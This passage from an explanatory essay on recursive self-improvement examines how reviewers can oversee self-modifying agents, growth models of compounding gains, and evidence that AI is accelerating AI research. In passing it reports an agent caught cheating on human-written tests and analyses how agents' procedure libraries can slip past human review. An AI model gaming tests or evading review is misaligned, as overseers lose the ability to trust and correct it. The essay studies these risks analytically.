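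The argument assumes that the text a reviewer reads is what controls the agent. In the GPU-code study, the best agent had acquired a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. The rule lowered each candidate's score according to how far it was from the median of the leading candidates, but this never changed their order and so had no effect on which one the agent chose. A reviewer who read the rule could easily have concluded that it protected the agent against lucky results. The researchers found the whole agent hard to interpret and couldn't tell which parts were useful and which were left over from earlier rewrites.

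Written advice is harder still to assess, because its effect depends on the model that reads it. The robot instructions that nearly doubled one model's score made another model perform worse. In SkillsBench, agents often didn't open their skills. So a reviewer can catch an obviously harmful instruction by reading a procedure, but has to run it to find out what the agent does with it.

Reviewers also run out of time. At five minutes each, reading 10,000 procedures would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and an agent could revise many of them before the reviewer finished. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for people to read quickly, though computers checked all 17 million lines within a day of its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide for human readers, but two days after the release it was still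 a 265-page working draft that relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians can trust the proof without reading all of it because a small, well-tested program checks each step, but no comparable program can check whether a library of debugging advice is safe.

Even a careful reviewer may miss a danger that comes from combining procedures. Suppose one of the repair agent's procedures saves a program's full settings to a shared folder whenever a test fails, and another attaches everything in that folder to a public bug report. Each is reasonable alone, but together they could publish a password. A library of 1,000 procedures has 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups. Reviewers could reduce the number they need to check by limiting which procedures can access private data or send anything outside, but they would have to enforce those limits in software that the agent can't rewrite.

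These problems weaken the safety argument but don't refute it. A large library is hard to review, but a reviewer can still examine one suspicious change, and can rarely isolate a change that small in a training update. Being able to examine single changes helps most with code that the agent changes slowly, and least with thousands of pages of advice whose effect depends on how a model interprets it.

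The weak claim requires only an evaluator that is right often enough for the accepted changes to help overall, and people can be part of that evaluator. The robot agent met this standard on tasks it hadn't practised. The strong claim requires the evaluator to stay reliable as changes become more ambitious, and none of these experiments tested that. People wrote the tests in all of these studies, and the one clear case of cheating was discovered because people could still read what the agent had changed.

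## Whether the gains compound or fade

An agent with a reliable evaluator can still run out of improvements worth finding. The fifth premise is that the gains don't shrink faster than the improver improves. A rising score isn't enough to show this, because the premise depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

### A growth model with one number

Suppose the repair agent's first round of self-improvement raises its ability by 20%, and each later percentage gain is the last one multiplied by a fixed number, f. With f = 0.5, the gains are 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Together they come to

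1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.46

so the agent never gets past about 1.46 times its starting ability, however long it continues. Other values of f lead to very different results:

| f | Ability after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.46 | Levels off near 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 1.65 | 3.4 | Levels off near 6.7 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 6.2 | Keeps growing by 20% a round |
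| 1.1 | 1.82 | 15.6 | Grows faster every round |

Two effects determine f. Each round makes the improver better, which raises f, and uses up some of the easiest improvements, which lowers it. If the improver becomes 30% more effective but the remaining improvements are only half as valuable, f is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. The new improver would beat the old one at equal budget, even though the agent's gains are fading.

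No experiment on stored procedures has measured f over many rounds. After three rounds, agents with f = 0.9 and f = 1.1 differ by only about a tenth, which random variation between runs can easily hide. The experiments on improvers mostly stopped after one or two revisions, and the one long comparison, between hyperagents, was inconclusive. Researchers would also need tasks with no top score, since gains on a test that stops at 100% must eventually shrink. The same problem weakens the V\*(W) bound.

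### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

In a 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how a self-improving system would grow. Yudkowsky argued that improving the optimiser, the thing that does the improving, differs in kind from ordinary progress. People have invented writing, science and computers, but their brains have hardly changed in that time. An AI that rewrites its own ways of thinking would change the optimiser as well as what it invents.

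Yampolskiy lists some of Yudkowsky's terms for how one improvement leads to another. In a "cascade", one development leads to another, as when a better log reader lets the repair agent discover a new debugging method. A "cycle" is a cascade that can repeat because the later development helps the earlier one. For example, a better method-writing instruction produces better methods, and the record of how those methods performed helps the agent revise the instruction again.

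Yudkowsky also thought that such a closed loop would probably either die out or explode, since steady growth requires returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which in the growth model means f = 1. But this argument assumes that f stays constant and that no other input grows. If f slowly falls from 1.1 to 0.9, progress can look fairly steady for many rounds. Developers can also keep a fading loop going by adding people and chips.

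Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small contributions, which many people and firms make and share. One system working on itself would have to out-invent everyone else combined, so Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy. The history of software mostly fits this view. A programmer who improved only their own tools would soon fall behind one who also used everyone else's.

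The main question is how many of those small contributions one system could make. A company can run a million copies of an agent and send a useful procedure from one copy to all the others within minutes. Hanson's process of shared invention would then take place inside one company. But the process works less well if the copies all have the same ideas, and Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that agents with the same training lack the variety it needs. The 30 agents that mostly failed on the same 23 software issues are a small example of this problem.

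### Limits on self-improving software

According to Yampolskiy's survey, f might be low because a program that optimises itself usually finds the easiest improvements first, and later ones are rarer and smaller. The program that sped itself up by 20% and then by 3% has an f of 0.15. Yampolskiy compares this to positive feedback in physical systems, which tends to end in a state that the system can't leave.

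To escape diminishing returns, a system would have to repeatedly replace its methods with fundamentally different ones. Suppose the repair agent finds old notes by reading its whole library. It could make the reading code 20% faster, then 3% faster, and then find no further gains. If it built an index instead, searches might become a thousand times faster, and it could then improve the index. Nobody knows how many such replacements exist. Yampolskiy says there may be a limit to the number of useful rewrites, and considers it an open problem whether a system can deliberately invent one more capable and complex than itself.

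The survey also recounts an opposing argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that if every AI can build a slightly more capable AI, enough generations will produce superintelligence. The argument depends on his assumption that a rise in intelligence brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design successors. With f = 0.5, every generation is more capable than its parent, but none reaches 1.5 times the ability of the first.

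### Estimates from software research

Economists have tried to measure whether research speeds itself up. Their models track A, the efficiency of AI software. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. If AI did all the research, better software would also let the same chips run more AI researchers.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on the "returns to research", which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) writes as r = λ/β. λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 0.5, and doubling A doubles the AI workforce. If r is 1.2, then λ is 0.6. The larger workforce makes discoveries 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6), but each further percentage gain is 1.41 times as hard to find (2^0.5), so the pace of progress rises by 7%. If r is 0.83,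 the pace falls by 6%.

The value of 0.83 comes from Erdil and colleagues, who estimated it from the history of computer chess. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites higher estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited.

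AI doesn't yet do all the research, so these estimates describe a possible future. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the present feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1:

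- The return to research effort is about 1, because software efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year.
- One more ECI point makes research about 9% more productive.
- Capabilities respond to efficiency with a strength of about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59. When efficiency triples, better AI roughly doubles research productivity, but productivity would have to triple to keep up the pace. The second number would have to be about 0.15 for the product to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues think that number has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. With a product below 1, progress slows but never levels off, which is a milder effect than f below 1 has in the simple model.

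This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency now improves tenfold a year. If that figure is used and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research effort rises to 2.1 and the product to 1.2, which is above the threshold. But research resources are probably growing faster too, which would lower both again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

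Compute bottlenecks could also weaken the feedback, since a million AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the effect of these bottlenecks depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it replaces them poorly, software progress can explode only if past discoveries make new ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which seems very unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues consider attempts to measure this substitution inconclusive.

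Tasks that only people can do may have a similar effect. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the long-run growth of research capacity depends on whichever is slower, the growth in effective computing power or the decline in the share of tasks that need a human.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could produce a "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose training a model has two stages, each taking 50 hours of computing. If AI makes the first stage ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. If AI makes it a thousand times as efficient, the total is still just over 50. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the second stage.

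### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish evidence about their own research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

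Anthropic also estimated that the share of its model research and development that Claude leads rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used access to Anthropic's internal data and staff to study how much faster the models themselves are improving, which the figures above don't measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times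 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, which bears directly on the fifth premise. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the bottleneck analysis is among the parts Anthropic redacted.

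If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who is at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
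2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster. After several months, the speedup needed is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about twelvefold, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in the spring reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR doubted that the true effect was so large.

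Cotra's calculation supports both sides of the argument about f. It shows strongly diminishing returns, since a tenfold boost to researchers only doubled the pace, and the boost has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. But a company can multiply AI labour far faster than it can hire people. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. So far, though, there is evidence of only one doubling in pace. To show compounding, METR would have to find a second doubling that resulted from the first.

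### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second dataset seems to show a sharper acceleration. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly each base model predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

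AI research agents might have caused this break, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. One of its founders described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If human researchers had accumulated ideas and OpenAI then applied them all with much more computing power, the loss would drop quickly without any feedback from AI, and the drop would end once those ideas were used up. That explanation fits the timing well, and the published losses can't rule it out.

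Loss also leaves out part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. In a 5 December research note, METR observed that two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss, and suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer.

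Changes in human-designed training methods have sped up progress before. Epoch AI, a research group, found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time developers started training models to reason at length. The fourth, which allows only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

### Procedures that lead to new weights

The research these figures describe uses both kinds of learning. Suppose an agent at an AI company looks for a better way to train models. It follows the instructions in its scaffold, writes and runs an experiment, and compares the results. If the new training method works, the company saves it as code, which makes it a stored procedure. But its value comes from the weights it produces. The next agent runs on those weights and may design better experiments because of them.

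The better algorithms in Cotra's calculation are largely procedures of this kind. Learning one speeds up further improvement, as the weak claim predicts. But the loop also changes the model's weights, so a doubled pace at Anthropic isn't evidence for the strong claim. An agent that could only add to its skill library might have a much lower f. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives one reason to expect this. He regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining.

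The loop also depends on people and chips. Researchers choose many of the questions, supervise the agents and decide which models to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities but calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Yampolskiy would call this "indirect" recursive improvement, because the human scientists involved don't improve along with their software.

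### The case for slower progress

Sceptics doubt that agents can take over the parts of research that people still do. Salvaggio argues that recent gains come mostly from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding. Choosing a research question has no answer that a program can check.

Salvaggio describes an experiment from summer 2026 that supports this. Researchers gave agents the questions behind papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design and run a study of each question, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for a study, but they failed to choose good hypotheses, use feedback or abandon an approach that clearly wasn't working. An agent with these weaknesses could greatly speed up a human team and still make little progress alone. Newer models may do better,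 since research agents' abilities changed quickly during 2026.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that a modest form of recursive self-improvement has existed for years, with people using one generation of models to help build the next. Thickstun thinks attempts to have models improve AI systems on their own have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps.

Forecasts differ by years. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa described a simple model, listed among METR's *Notes*, in which 99% of AI research is automated by around 2032. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. But some cautious forecasts have already proved too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

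Companies could narrow this disagreement by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast software efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. To study procedure learning in particular, a company could keep using one base model for a year and measure how much its research agents improved from new code, tools and instructions alone.
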